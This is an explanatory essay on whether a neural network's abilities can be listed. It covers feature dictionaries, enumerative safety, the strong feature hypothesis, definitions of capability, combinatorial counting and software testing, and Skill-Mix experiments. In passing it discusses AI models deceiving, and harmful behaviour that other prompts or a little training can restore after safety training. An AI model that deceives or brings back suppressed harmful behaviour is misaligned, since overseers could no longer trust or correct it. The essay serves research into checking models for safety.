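# Can the abilities of a neural network be listed? Composition, undecidability and fixed-depth transformers

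## Features, dictionaries and the idea of a complete list

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Since about 2023 its best-known product has been the feature dictionary, a long list of properties that a network appears to represent, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness, or a security flaw in a piece of code. Some researchers have hoped that a complete dictionary would let them go through everything a network can do and check that none of it is dangerous. The main objection is that features combine. If they do, a finite list of features might give rise to a set of abilities that is too large for anyone to list, or that no algorithm could determine.

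### Networks and forward passes

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple unit, called a neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs of the next. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network does well on a large body of examples. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, the finished network comes without documentation.

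Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer changes these vectors in two steps. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can take up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part, a small network of ordinary neurons, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. For a vector x that enters a layer:

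x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of everything earlier layers contributed, and researchers call it the residual stream. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and one run through all of them is a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

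### What a feature is

Interpreting single neurons sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models, because many neurons there respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that much of the later research builds on. A feature is a property, either of the input or of the ongoing computation, that a network represents. On this account, the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. If feature i has the direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present. The standard example comes from older work on word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

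The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because it would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. Defining it as any property that humans understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on structure that chemists have yet to notice. The paper settles on any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admits that this is slightly circular. Anyone who wants to list all features faces the same problem of definition.

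A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions for features causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active as well. Most features are rare (few sentences mention Martin Luther King), and the interference seldom matters when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, and they demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. It represented only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but more than two, with some interference, when they were rare. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons learned to compute absolute values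 for rare features drawn from a set of 100. The textbook solution takes two neurons per feature, but the network handled more features than it had neurons.

These experiments work because the researchers chose the features themselves. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) still gives this as the reason superposition can be measured exactly only in toy models. For the same reason, researchers can't check a dictionary against the true features to see whether it is complete.

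### How researchers extract a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo superposition after the fact. Researchers run the model over a large amount of text, record its activation vector x at one place, often the residual stream at a chosen layer, and train the autoencoder on those records. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary:

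f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one entry. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction, the sum penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Each activation is then described as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, or have another language model read them.

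*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) built feature dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 entries. About 65% of them never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. On an average token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is an impressive compression, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

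Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found dictionary entries for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts were more likely to be missing, and the pattern was regular enough to suggest that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries before it got its own. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features. They added that finding the rest with the methods of the time would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

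By 2026 dictionaries have become standard tools. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents an open collection that covers several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models layer by layer and is meant for model development as well as interpretation. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on an output language, uses public dictionaries for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These have between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries, with hundreds active at a time, and are at least a hundred times smaller than the dictionary for Sonnet. The visible growth has therefore been in the number of models and layers that have dictionaries, rather than in their size.

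### Enumerative safety

The idea of using such a list as a safety check comes from the same 2022 paper that set out superposition. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for claims such as "this model will never deliberately deceive". Testing cannot supply them, because it covers only a sample of inputs and the model might deceive on one that nobody tried. They suggested that with a list of all features, researchers could make claims about every feature, and in that sense cover the network's whole behaviour, including dangers nobody had thought to look for.

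In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe enumerative safety as explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that it will not do dangerous things. They call it an "ambitious dream". Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, called the idea vague and highly speculative in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), and worried that there might be too many features to understand. In that case, he hoped features would fall into families, as the entries of a large database do.

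In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues reject the crudest version of the check, which would pass a model if it had no "deception" entry. They argue that a model that has to represent the world will have to represent deception, because the world contains it. Consistent with this, Templeton and colleagues found entries in Sonnet related to lying, power-seeking and the production of biological weapons, and they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Elhage and colleagues propose a subtler kind of claim, for instance that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, a circuit being a group of features together with the weights that connect them. That is a better target, but it concerns what the network does with the entries and so is no longer a claim about the list. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a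 textbook on AI safety, similarly argues that the risk often lies in high-level behaviour, and that someone who inspects features one at a time can miss it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Enumerative safety also depends on a claim about networks that nobody has established. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that networks represent some of the things they compute with, perhaps many, as directions. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, considers this well supported. The strong claim is that networks represent all of them that way. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Finding more directions does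 little to confirm the hypothesis, because a method that searches for directions cannot find anything else.

The proposal needs the strong version because of the word "every". If part of what drives a network's behaviour is not a direction, an inspector who goes through all the directions will miss it. If some directions mean nothing in isolation, the inspector cannot tell whether they are safe.

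Smith gives reasons to expect both. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might devote a direction to something similar. The counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so the texts that activate it would explain little. Other knowledge may have no direction at all. A network could make legal knight moves in chess using a collection of small heuristics, none of which represents the rule for how knights move. Smith takes this possibility from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit.

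Templeton and colleagues found no features for 40% of the London boroughs and inferred that Sonnet had many more features than they had identified. In Smith's view, this inference holds only if a network must give each fact it stores its own direction. Templeton and colleagues partly concede this by noting that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City without an entry for the city itself. Smith seems right about the inference, but how much of what networks know is tacit remains an open question. He doubts that many researchers would defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he objects that the plan to catalogue everything assumes it.

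### Are the entries the right units?

Even if every feature is a direction, the entries of a dictionary may not be those features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether their entries are indivisible. They compared eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an old language model. They also used two dictionaries for the larger Gemma 2 2B.

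To test for completeness, they used a procedure they call stitching. They moved an entry from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one rebuilt the activations better. If it did, the entry carried information that the smaller dictionary had lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the information was already there and was now counted twice. Trying all combinations was infeasible, so they used a proxy and classed an entry as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2) with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Between the dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries they found 657 novel ones, including an entry for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. At each of four doublings, from 768 to 12,288 entries, the novel entries improved the reconstruction on average.

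Building larger dictionaries until nothing new turns up may not work, because a larger dictionary can also gain entries for combinations of features already listed. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each coloured shape and describe the blue square with a single entry. The larger dictionary contains no new information, but training favours it because the penalty on active entries is lower.

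To see whether real dictionaries do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary, to rebuild each entry from 2,304 more basic ones. It used about four per entry and accounted for 55.47% of the variance. The entry for Albert Einstein split into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E, and a few others. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model chose the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

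Nearly half of the variance stays unexplained, so the experiment supports the claim that many entries are partly compounds, but not that all of them split cleanly. Leask and colleagues also studied only two models, used no dictionary close in size to the Sonnet one, and leave open whether indivisible units exist. Still, the result makes it hard to know when to stop enlarging a dictionary, because a larger one adds both missing features and compounds of existing ones, and the training objective does not distinguish between them.

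Better methods might remove all of these difficulties with getting the list, but we would still have to ask whether a perfect dictionary would let us tell what the network can do. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct completion is Sacramento, and the five entries with the most influence on it were those for capitals, California, Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Lakers and Bryant. (They call the example somewhat cherry-picked.) A perfect dictionary would contain all five, but it would not need an entry for this question or for any of the others that the same five could help to answer. We could not tell from the entries alone which of those questions Sonnet would get right.

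## What an ability is and how many a finite set of features could give

One right answer about Kobe Bryant and Sacramento does not show that Sonnet has an ability. It could be a lucky guess, or the same sentence could have appeared in the training text. Even if the answer does come from an ability, that ability could be naming the capital of California, naming state capitals in general, or answering questions that take two steps. To count a network's abilities, we first have to define what an ability is.

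### When a model has an ability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a careful definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start with a crude test, asking the model one question and checking whether the answer is right, and then fix the test's flaws.

Even the crude test requires the evaluator to choose a set of queries and a success condition. For adding positive two-digit integers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum. The evaluator must also put the pair into words, for instance "What is 23 + 34?", and fix other background conditions, such as the method for turning the model's probabilities into text.

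A single correct answer is weak evidence of an ability because it may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic. A model with an ability must therefore succeed reliably over a range of queries. It need not succeed under all conditions, however. A model that does badly with one prompt may do well when the prompt includes worked examples, just as someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail to do so in a badly lit room without having lost the ability. So reliable success in some set of background conditions should be enough for a model to have an ability.

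That is still too generous. Suppose the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it is not adding. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin borrow the idea from the philosophy of human abilities that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. Since a language model may not try in any rich sense, they ask instead whether the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the queries whenever that is the best explanation.

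Two changes to the input test the explanation. Changing 23 to 24 changes the sum, so the output of a model that adds should change. Replacing "+" with "plus" doesn't change the sum, so the output should stay the same. A model that outputs 57 because the prompt requests it fails the first check, and one that follows an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. The evaluator discards such outputs and measures success on the rest.

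Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own definition. If safety training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech under any prompt, we would want to say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They mention an amendment that requires some suitable action to be practically available to the model. Actual safety training makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often, but other prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back, so a useful list of abilities would have to include things that the model seldom does.

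An ability is a kind of task that a system would perform reliably under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a model that has memorised every question it will meet in some job can do that job, even if it can't do the task in general.

### One ability or 8,100?

There are 90 positive two-digit integers and therefore 8,100 ordered pairs of them. Is adding them one ability, or one for each pair?

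The definition allows an ability as small as "adding 23 and 34", but it works badly at that size. There is only one query, so reliability can only mean giving the same answer each time. The check on the explanation also fails, because changing 23 to 24 produces a question that belongs to a different ability. Without that check, the definition would not distinguish a model that adds from one that has memorised the answer to this one sum. Harding and Sharadin concede that their check may not suit very specific abilities.

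Two papers disagree on whether to define abilities over groups of test items or over single items. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines an ability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. On this view, failing a single item doesn't establish that a model lacks an ability, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer may have caused the failure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats each query separately, and counts it as within the model's reach if the probability of a correct answer is high enough. A model could then have 8,000 of the sums within reach but not the other 100.

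Each approach is useful, but for the same model they can give counts that differ by a factor of 8,100. The count can grow much larger if any set of pairs may count as a kind of task, such as the sums whose first number is prime. There are 2^8,100 such sets, a number with 2,439 digits, and a pocket calculator would have an ability for nearly every one.

A count of abilities therefore means little until someone fixes the unit. The sensible unit seems to be a family of queries that share a success condition, where success on some predicts success on others the evaluator has not tried. By that standard, adding two-digit numbers is normally one ability. If a model got every sum right except those that involve carrying, it would be better to split the family in two, but we could learn that only by testing. "Adding any two numbers" covers infinitely many pairs, most of them too long for any model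 to read, so an accurate description of the ability would include a limit, such as twenty digits.

### Four things that a list could be

A list of everything a network can do can mean quite different things. The most literal is an inventory with a line for every item, which for two-digit addition would have 8,100 lines. Enumerative safety calls for this kind of list, because a reviewer can read all of it and find things that nobody expected. It only works if the collection is finite and fairly small.

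A printing procedure outputs items one at a time, so that every item eventually appears. For example, a program could print all correct sums of whole numbers, smallest first, although it would never finish. The drawback of printing procedures is that when an item hasn't appeared yet, a reviewer usually can't tell whether it ever will.

A generating rule states how to make all the items, as a grammar does for sentences. For example, a grammar might have two lines: "Ann slept" is a sentence, and "Ben said that" followed by a sentence is also a sentence. It generates "Ben said that Ann slept", "Ben said that Ben said that Ann slept", and so on. Applying the rule over and over gives a printing procedure, but the rule is more useful than the printout because it lets us reason about all the items at once. For instance, we can see that every sentence ends in "slept".

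Finally, a test determines whether a proposed item belongs to the collection. For example, one can test a proposed sum by adding the numbers and comparing the result. A reviewer with a reliable test for abilities could check whether a model can design a toxin, but would not learn about dangers they hadn't thought to check for. Some collections have a printing procedure but no test, a fact closely connected with Rice's theorem.

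An argument that rules out the inventory may not rule out the others. Nobody has an inventory of all correct sums, for example, but arithmetic works without one.

### Infinite and effectively unbounded

A network's abilities may seem infinite, and linguists have long argued about whether sentences are. The usual argument that they are is that putting "Ben said that" in front of any sentence makes a longer one, so no sentence is the longest and there are infinitely many. Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, accepts a simple argument of this type but adds that some languages, such as Pirahã, appear to lack the constructions it relies on.

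*Just How Big Are Natural Languages*, by Langendoen, reports the linguists Pullum and Scholz's claim that nobody has ever shown any natural language to have infinitely many expressions, and that the usual argument is either unsound or assumes its conclusion. Langendoen and Paul Postal had made the same point in 1984, before arguing that languages have more than countably infinitely many expressions. Speakers will confirm that we can extend a ten-word sentence, but we can't ask any speaker about a sentence that would take a thousand years to say. To claim that we could extend that sentence too is to assume that sentence length has no limit.

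*Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) goes further and treats infinity as a choice that linguists make when they model a language. It also points out circular reasoning in the literature, where some infer infinity from recursion (the use of a rule on its own output) and others justify recursion by the infinity of sentences. Pullum and Scholz seem right. A grammar without a length limit is simpler than one with an arbitrary limit, which is a good reason to use it, but its simplicity isn't evidence that infinitely many sentences exist.

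A finite dictionary of features has a finite number of combinations. Each of the 33,554,432 entries in Sonnet's dictionary can be on or off, which gives 2^33,554,432 combinations, a number with about ten million digits. Including the strength of each entry makes the total larger, but it is still finite because a computer stores each strength in a limited number of bits. To get infinitely many cases, something would have to grow without limit, such as the input or the text that a model writes and then reads back.

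A finite set of features could therefore give only finitely many abilities in a single forward pass, though too many for any feasible procedure to go through one by one. A test for membership in a finite collection always exists in principle, because a large enough table could list every member, so a large number of abilities can't by itself show that a question is undecidable.

### The counting argument

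The argument that features combine into too many abilities to list is usually made in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The network has finitely many features.
2. Features combine, so that several of them together affect an output.
3. Different combinations give different abilities.
4. There are too many combinations for anyone to go through.

It follows that nobody can draw up an inventory of the network's abilities.

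The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. A dictionary with n entries has n(n − 1)/2 unordered pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 unordered triples. Sonnet's largest dictionary therefore has about 5.6 × 10^14 pairs and 6.3 × 10^21 triples. A computer that processed a million groups a second would need 18 years for the pairs and 200 million years for the triples. Leaving out the entries that never became active helps little, because the remaining 12 million still have 7.2 × 10^13 pairs and 2.9 × 10^20 triples. Slightly fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the full dictionary has about 10^1,643 possible groups of 300.

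Another way of counting starts from the network's wiring and needs no dictionary. The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several heads, which work side by side and move different information between positions. Consider a model that has attention but no feed-forward parts, with L layers of H heads each. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever is in the stream when it reaches a layer can either carry on unchanged or go through one of the H heads. That makes 1 + H possibilities per layer and (1 + H)^L paths from input to output. Two layers of two heads have 9 paths. Twelve layers of twelve heads, the arrangement in GPT-2 Small, have

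13^12 = 23,298,085,122,481 ≈ 2.3 × 10^13

paths. One of them bypasses every head, 144 go through exactly one head, and 9,504 go through exactly two. About three quarters go through eleven or twelve.

This division into paths is exact only if we hold each head's attention weights fixed and ignore the rescaling steps between layers. It does not work for the feed-forward parts because they are not linear, meaning that their output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of their outputs for each input. The figure illustrates how quickly combinations multiply and does not measure anything in a real language model.

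The first premise is harmless if "feature" just means an entry in a dictionary, and the Sacramento example illustrates the second. The argument is weak at the third premise.

### From combinations to abilities

A short description can cover an enormous number of combinations. The output of the attention-only model is a sum over 2.3 × 10^13 paths, but twelve steps, each of which adds up the outputs of twelve heads, give the same total. Similarly, (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) has eight terms when written out but takes only two multiplications to compute.

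The third premise treats a difference in output as if it were a difference in ability. The network that represents three colours and three shapes might correctly describe all nine combinations, as "blue square", "red circle" and so on, but it would be odd to call these nine outputs nine abilities. If the network picks the first word from the colour and the second from the shape, we would say that it has two abilities, naming colours and naming shapes. With a thousand colours and a thousand shapes, it would have a million different outputs and still the same two abilities. Similarly, a table for single digits and a rule for carrying cover all 8,100 cases of adding two two-digit numbers.

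Other combinations may do nothing. An entry for a London borough and one for a chess opening might never be active together, or might be active together without either changing the other's effect. Nobody has looked at most combinations, so it is hard to say how common this is. Suppose 300 entries were active on each of the ten million tokens in the sample from Templeton and colleagues. Each token would contain 44,850 pairs, so the sample could contain at most 4.5 × 10^11 distinct pairs, less than a tenth of one per cent of all pairs in the dictionary. The rest may be irrelevant, but their absence from this sample is weak evidence of that.

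A defender of the counting argument can instead claim that many combinations, though not all, give abilities that no short rule predicts. This weaker premise is much more plausible, but there is a limit to how irregular the results can be. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, which take up about 4 × 10^9 bits at 32 bits each. The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues used for it has 98,304 entries, which form 1.6 × 10^14 triples. Suppose we ask one yes-or-no question about each triple, such as whether it makes the model succeed at something that no pair within it does. If the answers had no pattern, recording them would take 1.6 × 10^14 bits, about 40,000 times as many as the weights contain. Since the weights determine the answers, the answers must have a great deal of pattern.

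In a sense, then, a rule that generates everything the network does always exists, because the network is one. But nobody can read that rule and reason with it, as we could with the grammar in which every sentence ends in "slept". Whether a more readable rule exists depends on how regularly trained networks combine their parts. We can learn that only from experiments such as Skill-Mix, which tests whether language models can use several skills in one short text. Software engineers have faced a similar problem with programs, and in two cases they found regularities that made it manageable.

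### Checking every Linux kernel at once

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a large family of programs. Whoever builds a kernel chooses which options to switch on, and a tool called the preprocessor removes the code for the others. Engineers call such a family a software product line. *Scalable Analysis of Variable Software* (Liebig, von Rhein and colleagues, 2013) studied a version of Linux with 6,918 options and 6.5 million lines of code. The number of kernels one can build from such a system exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

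Some software errors occur only under certain combinations of options. Suppose one file defines a function only if option B is on, and another file calls that function only if option A is on. The error appears only when A is on and B is off. An engineer who builds one kernel with both options on and another with both off includes every line of code at least once but never sees the error. Similarly, a reviewer who approves the entries of a feature dictionary one at a time could miss problems that appear only when features are combined.

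Such errors are routinely caught by type checking, which verifies that a program uses every name and value as declared. Liebig and colleagues used a tool called TypeChef, which checks all kernels together by reading the code with the switches still in it. It builds a single tree for the whole family, with a branching point wherever an option makes a difference. Its table of names records the conditions under which each name exists, so the entry for the function in the example is "if B". When the tool reaches the call, it compares the call's condition with the function's and reports an error for "A and not B". A program for solving logical formulas then checks whether the kernel's rules permit that combination. The result is a short formula that covers every faulty kernel, however many there are, so it is a generating rule in the sense used above.

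Liebig and colleagues also timed this on Busybox, a set of Unix tools for small devices, and OpenSSL, a library for encrypted communication.

| System | Options | Type-checking one large configuration | Type-checking all configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busybox | 792 | 40 seconds | 223 seconds |
| OpenSSL | 589 | 64 seconds | 228 seconds |
| Linux | 6,918 | 5,060 seconds | 73,500 seconds |

Checking all configurations of the Linux kernel together took about 20 hours, roughly as long as checking 15 of them separately. Checking a sample that included every piece of code in the main source files at least once took about nine hours, but such a sample can miss errors that depend on a combination of options. A sample that covered every pair of options took more than 20 hours to compute and more than six days to check. Random sampling failed because none of a million random configurations satisfied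 the kernel's rules about which options may go together.

The researchers left out 470 of the 7,691 Linux files, mainly because the tool did not support some constructs in them, and they found no new confirmed defects in the versions they tested. The result still shows that the method is feasible at this scale, which is the only point needed here.

The method works because most of the code is common to many kernels and each option affects only a few places. TypeChef analyzes common code once, splits its analysis only where an option makes a difference, and merges the branches as soon as they agree. If every option affected every line, there would be nothing to merge, and the work would grow with the number of kernels. It also helps that TypeChef only checks whether each kernel has a type error, not what the kernel does when it runs.

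A neural network's weights aren't labeled by feature, and under superposition many features share the same neurons. A tool like TypeChef would first have to find out where each feature makes a difference. That might still be worth trying if most features turn out to affect only a few parts of the network.

### Testing every small group of settings

The other case does not require access to the code. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values. There are 10^20 combinations, far too many to test. But if every failure depends on at most four of the inputs, it is enough for every combination of values for every group of four inputs to occur in at least one test.

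There are 4,845 groups of four inputs and 10,000 combinations of values for each group, which makes 48,450,000 cases to cover. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers one case from every group, or 4,845 cases. Covering them all therefore takes at least 10,000 tests. Some duplication is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would be enough in practice.

The method therefore depends on how many settings real failures involve. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large data system at NASA. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, one or two settings accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. Failures of an early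 web browser and a web server needed at most six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen a failure that needed seven, and *Our Research Program*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same limit of six for thousands of failure reports.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* estimates that testers who stop at pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or even more, which is worse than the NASA and medical figures suggest. The limit of six summarizes past experience. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls it the "interaction rule" and states that it does not guarantee finding all defects. The records may also be biased. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and failures that need many conditions are harder to reproduce, so they are probably less likely to be counted.

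The method also requires each setting to have few values. If a setting has many, testers must sort them into a few classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. They must also be able to tell whether each output is correct. The method is less suitable for software whose failures depend on a sequence of events.

NIST lists machine learning among the applications of a related technique, which measures how many combinations of values a set of data covers. If we could switch 34 million features on and off at will, 29 tests would be enough to cover every on-or-off setting of every pair, according to a known formula from combinatorics. But each of those tests would have about half the features on, and in the real model fewer than 300 are active on an average token. With 300 active at a time, a test covers 44,850 pairs of active features, so covering all pairs takes at least 12.6 billion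 tests. That is within reach, since companies train language models on trillions of tokens, but covering all triples would take at least 1.4 × 10^15 tests.

These are best cases, because researchers can't choose which features a text will activate. The Sacramento completion depends on five features, which suggests that testing triples would not be enough. Covering all groups of five would take at least 1.8 × 10^25 tests, so groups of that size are manageable only if their effects mostly follow from those of smaller groups.

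## Whether language models combine skills in ways they were not trained on

The counting argument depends on features combining, and one completion about Kobe Bryant is weak evidence that they do. Most of the evidence concerns skills, such as using a metaphor or applying one function, which researchers can test separately and then together without looking inside the model. If the training text contains the combination, a model that passes the combined test may have learned it as a single pattern. Outsiders can't check this for a commercial model because they can't search its training text.

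### A theory of random mixtures

Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect models to combine skills in new ways, in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They treat language as a large collection of short texts and assume that understanding each text takes k skills drawn at random from a long list. One of their examples is an old test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. A model that can't decide between the councilmen and the demonstrators will often predict the surrounding words badly.

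Arora and Goyal therefore assume that a model's mistakes on such questions closely track its excess prediction error, the error left after subtracting the part due to the natural unpredictability of language. Scaling laws are empirical formulas for how this error falls as models grow. Under the law Arora and Goyal use, a model with ten times the weights and ten times the training text has roughly half the excess error.

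Suppose a model misunderstands an unknown 10% of all texts, which might all involve the same few skills. Because each text uses a random set of skills, the misunderstood texts can make up most of the texts that use a skill for only a limited share of the skills. If each text uses 16 skills, the formula guarantees that, for at least 80% of the skills, the model understands at least 75% of the texts that use that skill. The formula guarantees almost nothing if each text uses only two skills.

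The proof extends its guarantee from single skills to pairs by joining texts into bundles of two. A bundle counts as a failure if the model misunderstands either text, so bundles fail about twice as often as single texts. Scaling the model up tenfold halves the failure rate, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs. Scaling it up tenfold again extends the guarantee to groups of four. Thirty thousand skills form 3.4 × 10^16 groups of four, far more than any training text could contain, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must handle many that it has never seen.

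The argument proves less than it seems to. Real texts don't mix skills at random; legal reasoning, for example, mostly appears alongside legal vocabulary. The two skills in a pair can also come from different texts in a bundle, so a model could satisfy the guarantee by understanding a metaphor in one text and a syllogism in another, without ever using both skills in the same text. Arora and Goyal deliberately avoid defining what it means to combine skills, so their theory gives a reason to look for combination but can't replace a test.

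### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built such a test, *SKILL-MIX*. They collected 101 language skills, each with an entry or listing on Wikipedia, and 100 uncommon topics such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a short text on the topic that used all k skills. A typical request was for two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an inference of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The text could have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least two skills had to share a sentence. This rules out a case that the theory allowed, in which each skill appears in a separate text.

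An answer earned one point for each skill it demonstrated, and one point each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 graded every answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model wrote three answers per question, and only the best one counted. The researchers tried the test with k = 4 themselves and needed more than seven minutes per question.

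A stricter version of the test dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it. The table gives the percentage of questions with full marks.

| Skills requested | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 95 | 53 | 40 |
| 3 | 68 | 66 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 52 | 48 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 36 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 29 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

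Most other models of the time failed to combine three skills. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the number of skills at which it failed is mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is a calculation about novelty.

Yu and colleagues estimated from a public training corpus that an average uncommon skill has a frequency of at most 1.44%, that an average topic has one of at most 0.22%, and that there are at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of each other, the expected number of times that a given set of five skills and a topic occurs together is at most

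0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 0.07

So the corpus contains at most about 7% of these combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if GPT-4 got every combination in the corpus right, more than a third of its successes would be on combinations that are not in the corpus. With six skills, the corpus contains at most 0.1% of the combinations and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of its successes would be on combinations that are not in the corpus.

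The five-skill result is fragile. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, assumes a corpus of two trillion tokens and estimates that it contains 11% of the combinations, almost the same as GPT-4's score. The paper also notes that GPT-4 may have trained on more tokens than that. The six-skill result has much more room for error, but it also assumes independence, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, although the researchers spot-checked the grades and found that human graders disagreed with each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's. I don't expect these problems to account for a gap between 0.1% and 8%.

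The number of abilities these scores represent is harder to determine. The 84 skills in the strict version form about 31 million groups of five. GPT-4 would get a best-of-three score of 12% if it always succeeded on 12% of the groups and never on the rest. It would also get that score if it succeeded on about 4% of its attempts at every group. Because an ability requires reliable success, GPT-4 would be able to combine the skills in about 3.7 million groups in the first case and in none in the second.

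### Combining is something a model can learn

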